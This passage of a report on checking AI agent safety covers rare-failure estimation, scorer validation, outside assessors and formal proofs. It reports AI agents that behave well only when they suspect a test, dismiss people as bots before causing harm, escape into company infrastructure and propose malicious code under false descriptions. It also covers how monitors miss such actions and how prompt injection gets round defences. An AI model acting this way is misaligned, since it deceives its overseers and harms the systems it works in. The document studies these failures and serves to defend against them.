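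Developers often report zero failures without giving the upper limit on the failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent, the upper limit is about 0.11%. A single failure in 3,000 runs would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. A vendor that fixes the fault can't then drop that run from the total, because the other 2,999 runs tested the old agent.

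The limit is too low if the runs are not independent. For the vendor's 1,000 runs, the limit is 0.3%, but if the five runs of each request always agree, there are only 200 independent results and the limit rises to 1.5%.

The rate estimated from Anthropic's July search depends on whether one counts affected runs or separate incidents. Six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval from about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. But Anthropic reports that four of the six came from the same evaluation and hit the same organisation. Counting three separate incidents instead changes the 95% interval to one in 228,000 to one in 16,000.

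The count was also incomplete, as the missed fourth incident brought the total to seven runs. The choice of denominator is a bigger problem. Seven runs in the 481 million transcripts of the wider search is a rate almost 3,000 times lower than six in 141,006, but most of the 481 million had nothing to do with hacking. For an agent that has an open internet connection and is told to attack a target it can't reach, the rate could be far higher than either figure. None of these figures can be used to predict how often the clinic's agent would misbehave.

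### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers have developed two ways to estimate rare failures without millions of runs. One extends the pattern of near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad output, even if it produced a good one. They convert this probability q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), and take the ten highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then at the top of the range:

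log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to those ten points and extend the line to estimate the risk from the worst prompt among, say, 90,000. In their tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out the method's two assumptions, that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the chance that a response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all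 11 models. They propose training models to make the forecast accurate, which reduced its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. This may help a developer, but an auditor would have to check that the forecast had also improved for kinds of prompt not used in training.

The other approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then weight each bad response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose 1,000 responses from the altered model include 200 failures, each 2,000 times less likely from the original. The estimated rate for the original is 200 × (1/2,000) / 1,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Rare Event Estimation via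 Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the estimate can become badly unstable if the altered model rarely fails in the ways the original does, because a few responses then get enormous weights.

Reichherzer and colleagues combine the two ideas. They take a safety-trained model and move it back toward its state before that training until failures are frequent. From one batch of responses, they measure the failure rate and how fast it is changing, then use these to estimate the failure rate of the safety-trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. With about 1,000 labelled responses, the method could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. It assumes that the trend in the failure rate stays the same when failures become rare.

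These results come mostly from single responses or short pieces of code, so they may not carry over to an agent that makes dozens of tool calls. The method of Reichherzer and colleagues also needs both versions of the model and the probability of every possible next token. A developer has these for its own model, but the clinic doesn't.

### Checking the scorer

These calculations assume that the scorer recognises every failure. If it catches only 80% of mix-ups, the limit after 3,000 clean runs is 0.125%, not 0.1%. If it can't detect mix-ups at all, the runs set no limit.

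Some apparent agent errors are mistakes in the answer key. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) audited τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, and found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore used only the other 26 tasks, and agents scored significantly higher on them. The agents also appeared better at judging their own success, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

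Other errors come from how runs are counted and graded. *Rollout Cards* (2026) regraded runs released by other researchers, using different reporting conventions. Scores changed and some rankings reversed without any new runs. A 2026 audit of several families of tool-use benchmarks by Bhat and colleagues found brittle rules, AI judges with inconsistent verdicts, and graders that disagreed with people (cited in Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026, *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*).

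In October 2026, Adeniji and colleagues tested detectors, programs that label an agent's behaviour, and found that a detector can apply its rule correctly and still misdescribe the run. They gave eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong answer to 15% of calls, with up to 1,000 runs per model. Because they knew the correct result of every calculation, they could follow each error through the transcript.

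The models often replaced a wrong value silently. In one run the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the model continued with 6 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. Because the calculation was not repeated, a detector for verification recorded that the model had not checked. Depending on the model, between 10% and 85% of the errors whose effect the researchers could trace were silently corrected in this way.

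A person who reviewed the detector's labels found the opposite mistake more often. Among 81 runs, the reviewer found 6 in which the model had verified a result. The detector reported 16, of which only 4 were right. It had mostly counted repeated calls by models stuck in a loop. The detector agreed with the reviewer on 83% of runs, but a rule that always answers "not verified" would have agreed on 93%.

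Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, A, with the agreement E that chance alone would produce:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E) = (0.83 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two people labelled a random sample of 40 runs without seeing the detector's labels, and the kappa between them was also 0.29. "Verification" was apparently too vague to score reliably. The remedy is to score something observable, such as whether the clinic's agent looked up the patient number again before sending the email.

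A second task showed that good behaviour on easy tasks may not carry over. The agents had to look up chemical energies that they could not work out for themselves, and they used a wrong value from the database in 681 of 702 traceable cases. They also used 63% of the wrong results from the same faulty calculator, compared with 11% in arithmetic, though the numbers and the errors differed between the tasks. A vendor that tests only whether an agent checks simple sums would learn little about how it handles kidney results.

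Technical faults also distorted the scores. With no errors planted in its tools, one model scored 52% on the chemistry task overall, but 97% on the runs that the server handled correctly. In the remaining runs, the server had mostly turned the model's tool calls into plain text. These runs shouldn't count as the model's failures, but the report should state how many there were.

To validate a scorer, a tester should compare it with human reading:

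- Draw runs at random from those that passed as well as those that failed. If people read 300 randomly chosen passes and find no missed failure, the 3/n rule says that at most about 1% of passes hide one.
- Use at least two readers who can't see the scorer's labels or each other's. In the first review by Adeniji and colleagues, the reviewer could see the labels and confirmed all of them in one step for 67 of 90 runs, which favours agreement.
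- Publish the counts of misses and false alarms, together with the score of a trivial rule. A single agreement rate isn't enough.
- Plant known failures, such as swapped patient numbers, and count how many the scorer finds.
- After repairing a scorer, test it on transcripts that nobody used for the repair.

This takes many hours of skilled reading, and for the clinic's agent some of the readers would have to be clinicians. A vendor can reduce the work by using a script to check facts such as recipients and patient numbers, so that people only review questions about meaning.

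### When the model recognises the test

Test results apply to real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise provides the clearest current evidence that it may not. Models in the exercise did severe harm only after writing that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in its reasoning in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion.

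Models also mistake real systems for tests. Anthropic inserted a question into two transcripts from its real incidents, just before a harmful step. Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real about 65% of the time in one transcript and 79% in the other, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so at most 22% of the time. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards assuming a simulation when they are uncertain because so many of their training environments are simulated.

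The resulting error can go in either direction. A model may behave worse than it would in a clinic if it thinks it is playing a game, or better if it suspects someone is grading its conduct. The second error is more dangerous for a compliance result because the agent passes. Anthropic expects such selective good behaviour to become harder to rule out as models improve, and the UK institute's trouble with GPT-6 Astra suggests that this has begun.

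More runs can't correct for an agent recognising that it is being tested. Suppose an agent always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of 3,000 runs. Only the other 300 runs are evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. In practice nobody knows the exact share, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. A compliance report should still state how often the agent mentioned being tested and give separate results for those runs. The EU Code already calls for developers to document how a test environment differs from the real one, and that documentation should include this figure.

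**More realistic tests** are one response to models recognizing that they are being tested. Anthropic admits that its simulation can be recognizable, for example because an AI writes the messages from supposed humans and they read that way. The clinic could do better by mixing invented patients into the agent's ordinary work and having the mail gateway hold back their emails. But testers must keep improving their simulations as models improve. And if models learn in training that convincing environments are often fake, they may treat a real hospital as another test.

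**Monitoring in use** avoids the problem of artificial settings because the work is real. If people check 3,000 real emails and find no mix-up, the 3/n limit applies to the clinic's own patients, as long as the agent and its work stay the same. Anthropic got no warning from its pre-release audits of the behaviour behind its incidents, and it now also relies on live monitors.

Monitors also miss problems. Anthropic tested a filter from its coding product that checks each proposed action, using three of the incidents. The filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, whose run looked more like an ordinary exercise. A monitor is another scorer, so it needs the same validation against human reading. The clinic needs the tests to decide whether to start using the agent, and once it is in use, the clinic needs monitoring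 to decide whether to continue.

### When a result expires

A test result describes one configuration at one time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that organisations migrate databases, change data formats and update tools after a test, and recommends testing again at intervals to catch a gradual decline. How much to repeat depends on the change:

| What changed | What to repeat |
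|---|---|
| Model version, even under the same name | The full test |
| System instructions, or the harness's rules for retries and summaries | The full test |
| A new tool or a new tool description | Tasks that could involve the tool, and every check for forbidden actions |
| Wider permissions | New tasks that tempt the agent to misuse the added access, and the isolation check |
| Narrower permissions | A sample, to see whether the agent looks for a way round |
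| Data format or type of patient | A sample of tasks rebuilt with the new data |
| Scorer | No new runs if the transcripts are complete, but a new score for all of them |
| Number of users | No new runs, but a new estimate of possible failures per day |
| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | A small fixed set of tasks at regular intervals |

Changes of wording deserve more caution than they usually get. In the same study, most models handled injected tool failures and altered data formats well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the task. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a vendor that edits one sentence of the system instructions can't assume the old result still holds.

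Retesting on the same tasks makes a comparison more precise, because the tester can look at the difference on each task. Suppose the old and new agents both pass about 80% of 100 tasks. If each agent is tested on a different set of tasks, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points. If both are tested on the same set and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 4 points. Even then, a retest of this size will reliably detect only a large decline.

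The limit on rare failures applies to a new model only if there is an argument that the relevant behaviour is unchanged. Without one, the vendor needs another 3,000 clean runs after a model update to claim 0.1% again. With invented patients and an automatic scorer, these runs may require little more than computing time. If the provider updates the model faster than the vendor can retest, the clinic can stay on the tested version for as long as the provider offers it, or have a doctor check every lookup until the new runs are complete. The vendor should state in its certificate that a change to the model, harness, tools or permissions suspends the claim.

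## What independent assessors need to see

The clinic can't check most of the vendor's evidence itself. It can't see the runs the vendor discarded or test the model without its safeguards, and it has few clinicians free to read transcripts. An outside assessor could do this work, but the developer and the vendor usually decide what the assessor sees, which limits what the assessor can conclude.

### What each level of access can show

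The EU Code of Practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
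| AL1, "black box" | The assessor sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey box" | Also a limited view of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next token | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white box" | All the internals, and permission to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

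With AL1 access, an assessor could rerun the vendor's 200 requests. Any mix-up would be solid evidence of a fault, but a clean result would be harder to interpret because the assessor couldn't tell whether the model had seen the requests in training.

At AL2, the assessor can also see how close the model came to acting differently. Suppose the model is about to look up a patient and assigns a probability of 1 in 5,000 to the wrong patient's number. An AL1 assessor would need thousands of runs to have a good chance of seeing that mistake, while an AL2 assessor can read the probability from a single run. The figure applies only to that moment in that run, so the assessor still needs to test a wide range of tasks.

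At AL3, the assessor can retrain the model to find out whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show, and can use the model's internal activity to search for weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate risk assessments. It also creates the greatest risk that someone steals or misuses the model.

They believe their levels of access match three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. On that reading, the lowest level of access counts as best practice, so a developer could call an assessment "best practice" even if outsiders saw little more than a customer does.

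Assessors also need enough time. In 2025, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An assessor with AL3 access for four days may not have time to build a test that uses it.

The three levels are for measuring what a model can do. An assessor who wants to know what an agent did, or how a company handled it, needs other evidence:

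| Evidence | What an assessor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | What the agent did and wrote in those runs | Whether the company handed over every relevant run |
| Internal documents and logs | Which rules, alerts and test results the company had, and when | What people decided without writing it down |
| Training data and reward rules | Whether test tasks leaked into training, and whether training rewarded cheating | Whether this caused the behaviour, unless someone retrains the model without the suspect data |
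| Staff accounts | Why people let a run continue, or ignored an alert | Whether they remember correctly and feel free to speak |

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best-documented recent case of outsiders working with this kind of evidence. On 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR set out what a full investigation would need. The first column below follows The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

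| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate events | About 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
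| Automated searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the internal model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the behaviour would recur.

The team consisted of two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already published, and OpenAI added the last, on whether the test itself had contributed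 to the behaviour. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

During the two days on site originally planned, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps in its early drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them also in the first set, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. These changed the findings. For example, the team had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in a joint project, but learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. A company can select the wrong evidence even in good faith, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead.

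The team could partly check whether the larger set was complete. It drew 100 random messages from the board, looked for the transcript of the run that wrote each one, and concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is similar to matching the clinic's two email logs, but it is weaker evidence because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

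Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents under investigation. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It missed a large amount of data in one draft chart, and in another task it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code under an innocent description, Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies but is not confident that it would have caught them. A model from another developer would have had less in common with those agents, but OpenAI would have had to send its transcripts to a competitor.

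METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This is useful because it gives readers a claim they can hold METR to, even though they can't judge redactions they can't see.

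In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders in, but object that the company that built the models also chose the investigators, the dates and the data, and will decide what to do about the findings. They add that three people had only six days for a job of this size. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood member of the team, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. His colleague Ajeya Cotra wrote that outside investigation shouldn't depend on companies volunteering for it.

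METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relations with developers, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next incident. It says this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. It also says that human readers would have made fewer errors than AI but could not have covered the material in the time available.

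Both sides are mostly right because they are talking about different things. The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and it clearly marks its weak points. It offers almost no evidence about how OpenAI ran its tests or responded to warnings, which a regulator or a hospital would want to know before trusting the company again.

### Assessors who stay

Assessors who already work inside a company don't have to negotiate access after something goes wrong. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends giving assessors continuous access similar to an employee's, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. The assessors would first examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well aligned its models are.

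There is some evidence that letting outside assessors attack a developer's internal systems uncovers vulnerabilities. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and in October one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. An assessor who could only query the models could not have looked for them.

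Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced employee-like access for a METR team that will publish the results of its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the team has six members, with company computers, desks and nearly the same access to tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Akinai adds that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of the team's risk analysis, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

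Assessors with their own logins can search for evidence instead of asking staff to select it, which is the main improvement on the OpenAI investigation. They also have time to notice that something is missing. However, Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

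### Who chooses, who pays, who publishes

So far, developers have mostly chosen their own assessors. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select, and proposes an independent body to accredit assessors and fund their work. "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes also test models, but those institutes often depend on companies' goodwill. The UK's AISI, for example, has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

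People often compare embedded assessors with the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations. Those inspectors work for the regulator, which decides where to send them and normally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the plant. Embedded AI assessors currently have no regulator to employ and assign them, and no similar limit on how long they stay.

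Payment is a less obvious problem when the assessor takes no fee. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so $400,000 of credits alone is unlikely to sway it. The need for future access probably puts more pressure on METR than money does, because it also uses companies' free access and tokens for its general research and engineering, and it can't do its work at all if developers stop cooperating.

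Donors can have interests too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 evaluation organisations, for its members' ties to the industry through funders and staff who move between developers and evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports similar attacks on some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the research on AI risk. These links give a reader good reason to want a second assessor with different backers, though they don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

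The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, includes several of the right conditions. It says developers should not own or govern an assessor, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. They should also admit several assessors and let them say publicly where they disagree. Accenture, one of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, seems to fail the condition on other business, since the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025.

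The Forum also has a formal standard for independence, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The gap on job offers looks easy to close. An assessor's contract could bar its staff from joining the company they assessed for a year after the report, as other professions do.

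The letter conflicts most clearly with practice on **publication**. It demands full editorial control for the assessor, but OpenAI and Anthropic both kept some right to redact. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in its four-company pilot earlier in 2026, in which each company received a private report and approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. Some redaction is reasonable, since a report on weak security could help an attacker. The contract should list the permitted grounds for redaction and name someone outside both organisations to settle disputes. The assessor should also be free to publish the overall conclusion, whatever the company removes.

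**Liability** for a wrong opinion is unsettled in AI. The closest precedent for the clinic comes from medical devices. In a 2017 case about faulty breast implants, the EU's Court of Justice left a certifier's liability to national law and found no general duty to make surprise visits or inspect devices. The EU's AI Act requires the outside bodies that assess some high-risk products to carry liability insurance in most cases, but it doesn't specify when they must pay. Full liability would drive away anyone offering a free six-day review, but an assessor with no liability risks only its reputation. A fair contract might make the assessor liable for careless or invented work, and the developer liable for its agent and any evidence it withheld.

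Rules on independence won't help if the assessor examines the wrong thing. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 analysis by the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. A useful assessment scheme for the clinic would start from the mix-up and its possible causes, then use those to determine which tests and documents the assessor needs.

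Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the risk is that people lose control of AI. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to check, and there is no settled way to measure the risk. The clinic's problem is easier because it is a matter of fact whether an email contains the right patient's results.

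### Checking evidence without handing it over

Developers often refuse access because the model could leak, and a clinic can't give outsiders its patients' charts. Several methods let an assessor check secret evidence without taking it away.

The simplest option is **a secure room**. The company puts the documents on a computer with no outside connection, screens the assessor and supervises the visit. The assessor reads and takes notes, which the company checks before they leave the room. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries use such rooms routinely. METR used a version of this method on its visits to OpenAI, so the method already works for more than a thousand very long transcripts. The main burden is staff time, and the assessor can't tell from a visit whether the company left documents out.

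**Attested hardware** lets two parties combine their secrets on a machine that neither can look inside:

1. The developer and the assessor agree on the evaluation program and calculate its hash.
2. A special processor loads the program into encrypted memory, hashes what it has loaded, and signs the hash with a key built into the chip.
3. Both parties check the signature and the hash. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the assessor sends the encrypted test tasks.
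4. The program runs the test and releases only the signed result.

The extra computing overhead can be small. In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100 chip, Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model. Organising the test may be harder because, as Charnock and colleagues note, such systems still need all the parties online at once. Trust in the result also depends on the chip's security. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre, so a neutral site would be safer.

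**Zero-knowledge proofs** show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, and they rely on mathematics rather than trust in a chip. To prove a test score, the developer first publishes a commitment to the model, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer and the assessor then agree on the tasks and the scoring rule. The developer runs the model and produces a proof that each answer came from the committed weights. Anyone can check this proof, and a further proof can cover the scoring. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) describes such a scheme.

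Proofs of this kind are hard to scale to a full test. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes on a single graphics chip. If each of the vendor's 1,000 runs needed ten such proofs, they could take up to 2,500 hours, or more than three months, on that chip. Leading models are far larger. Later methods may well be faster, but proving a full test of a leading agent still seems to require much more computation than using attested hardware.

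These proofs are also awkward to use with agents. They work with whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model first, and the converted version may round differently from the one on sale. A proof can show that the model gave a certain answer after reading a patient's chart, but not that the chart came from a real record server. The developer could also commit to 20 versions of a model and publish only the best score, unless the assessor specifies one version beforehand.

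None of these methods shows that the test was any good. A proof that the agent scored 100% is valid even if the scorer can't recognise a mix-up, so someone still has to check the tasks and the scorer.

### The assessors' own security

An assessor with access to several developers' unreleased models is an attractive target. In March 2026 someone stole a key that METR used for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. According to METR, a researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that failed without warning and left the server open to the internet. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations always use a lot of computing and the credits were free and had no spending limit.

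In May, attackers probed METR's public systems. At about the same time, a bug in its transcript viewer exposed unpublished data, including some sensitive-model output that should not have been in the viewer's database. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained any non-public data. It has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, added alerts for unusual use of keys and hired a head of security.

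METR already had more protection than a small assessor is likely to have. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality and its use of animal codenames for unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. An outside auditor had also examined its evaluation platform for METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). A Type 1 report covers the design of security controls at one point in time, not how well they work over the following months. The stolen key was on a personal server outside the platform. Anyone hiring an assessor should ask which systems its security audit covers.

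Secrecy also limits what the public can learn. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, and warns them that even confirming a lack of access can reveal information. Developers would share very little without such rules, but the rules leave the best-informed outsiders least free to speak outside their official reports.

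## What can be proved about an agent's safety

Even an assessor with full access can test only some of what an agent might do, and 3,000 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.1%. A formal proof can cover every possible run, including those nobody thought to test. But it applies only to a mathematical description of the system and establishes only the property that someone wrote down.

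### From a theorem to a safe agent

A formal proof establishes a statement of this form:

If the assumptions A hold, every run of the described system D has the property P.

Researchers often write such proofs in Lean, a programming language with a small built-in program, the kernel, that checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, there is little room to dispute that the statement follows from the definitions. Three gaps remain between that statement and "the agent is safe":

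- **The specification.** P may not express what people care about. It might be "a doctor approved every email", when the patients wanted "no email contains someone else's results".
- **The description of the world.** D may leave out something that matters, such as a second way to send messages.
- **The match with the running system.** The software in use may differ from D because of a compiler bug, or because someone changed a setting after the proof.

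### A mail gateway, proved in outline

Suppose the clinic wants to prove that its mail gateway never sends an email without a matching approval. The description D has three lists: approvals issued, approvals used and emails sent. Each approval is for one recipient and one exact text. Only two kinds of event can occur:

1. The approval server issues a new approval after a doctor clicks.
2. The agent asks to send a text to a recipient. If the gateway finds an unused approval for that recipient and text, it marks the approval as used and then sends the email. Otherwise it refuses.

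The property P is that every sent email has its own used approval, with the same recipient and text. The proof shows that P is true at the start and that no event can make it false:

- At the start there are no emails, so P holds.
- Issuing an approval changes neither the sent emails nor the used approvals.
- A refused request changes nothing.
- A granted request adds one email and uses up one matching approval. That approval was unused until then, so no earlier email relied on it.

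P therefore holds after any number of events. No step of the proof depends on what the agent asks for, so the result holds whether the agent is good, confused, hijacked or malicious.

The theorem depends on small details of how the gateway works. If the gateway sent the email first and marked the approval as used afterwards, a crash in between could let one approval cover two emails. If it handled two requests at the same moment, it could also treat the same approval as unused for both. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) proves a fuller version of this theorem for a policy checker with a core written in Lean. The proof assumes that calls arrive one at a time, and the checker uses up the approval even if the email then fails to send.

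The theorem leaves several things open:

- **Harmful content that someone approved.** The checker built by Shivakumar and colleagues confirms that an approval exists, not that the reviewer judged correctly.
- **Another channel.** If the agent can also fill in a web form, patient data can leave without passing the gateway. In one of the team's tests, someone had registered a tool with fewer effects than it really had, and the checker let through a deletion that nobody had declared.
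- **A fault below the proved layer.** Ordinary Python code carries each call to the Lean core and then runs the tool. If that code sent a different text from the one the core had checked, the theorem would not help.
- **Usefulness.** A gateway that refuses every email also satisfies P. The team's analysis therefore searches separately for a run that completes the task, and labels the result "vacuous" if it finds none.

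The specification is the easiest part to get wrong, even when the proofs contain no mistakes. In the team's main example, an agent must send Alice the public part of a private report. The original policy required the text to be classed as public, so the agent could send her unrelated public text instead. The team added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields. An attacker's text could still go through that tool and on to Alice, so they needed another rule about the tool's input.

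### Guarantees enforced around the model

The gateway proof works because it doesn't depend on the model. Much of the progress since 2025 also comes from proving properties of the software around an unverified model. These proofs usually address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads, such as a line in a referral letter telling it to send every chart to a stranger.

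CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses two models to separate the user's instructions from untrusted data. One plans the task as a short program but never reads untrusted data. The other reads the data and returns values, but can't call tools. At the clinic, the planning model might write a program that fetches the kidney results, finds the specialist's address in the referral letter and sends an email. The hidden line can't add a step to that program, but it could still change the address. So CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it before each tool call, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains.

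This tracking can miss leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only on the branch that a program takes. Suppose a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low. If the variable stays unchanged, its value reveals that the balance is not low, but CaMeL still treats it as public. A retry loop outside the tracked part can also leak information. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can trigger enough retries can extract the whole secret. CaMeL has no theorem that rules out such leaks.

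*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which labels data as secret or public and as trusted or untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable that the planning model can pass along without reading. The paper proves a property called explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't be copied directly to a forbidden place. The proof doesn't cover what an observer might infer from the agent's choice of tools or from timing.

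This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
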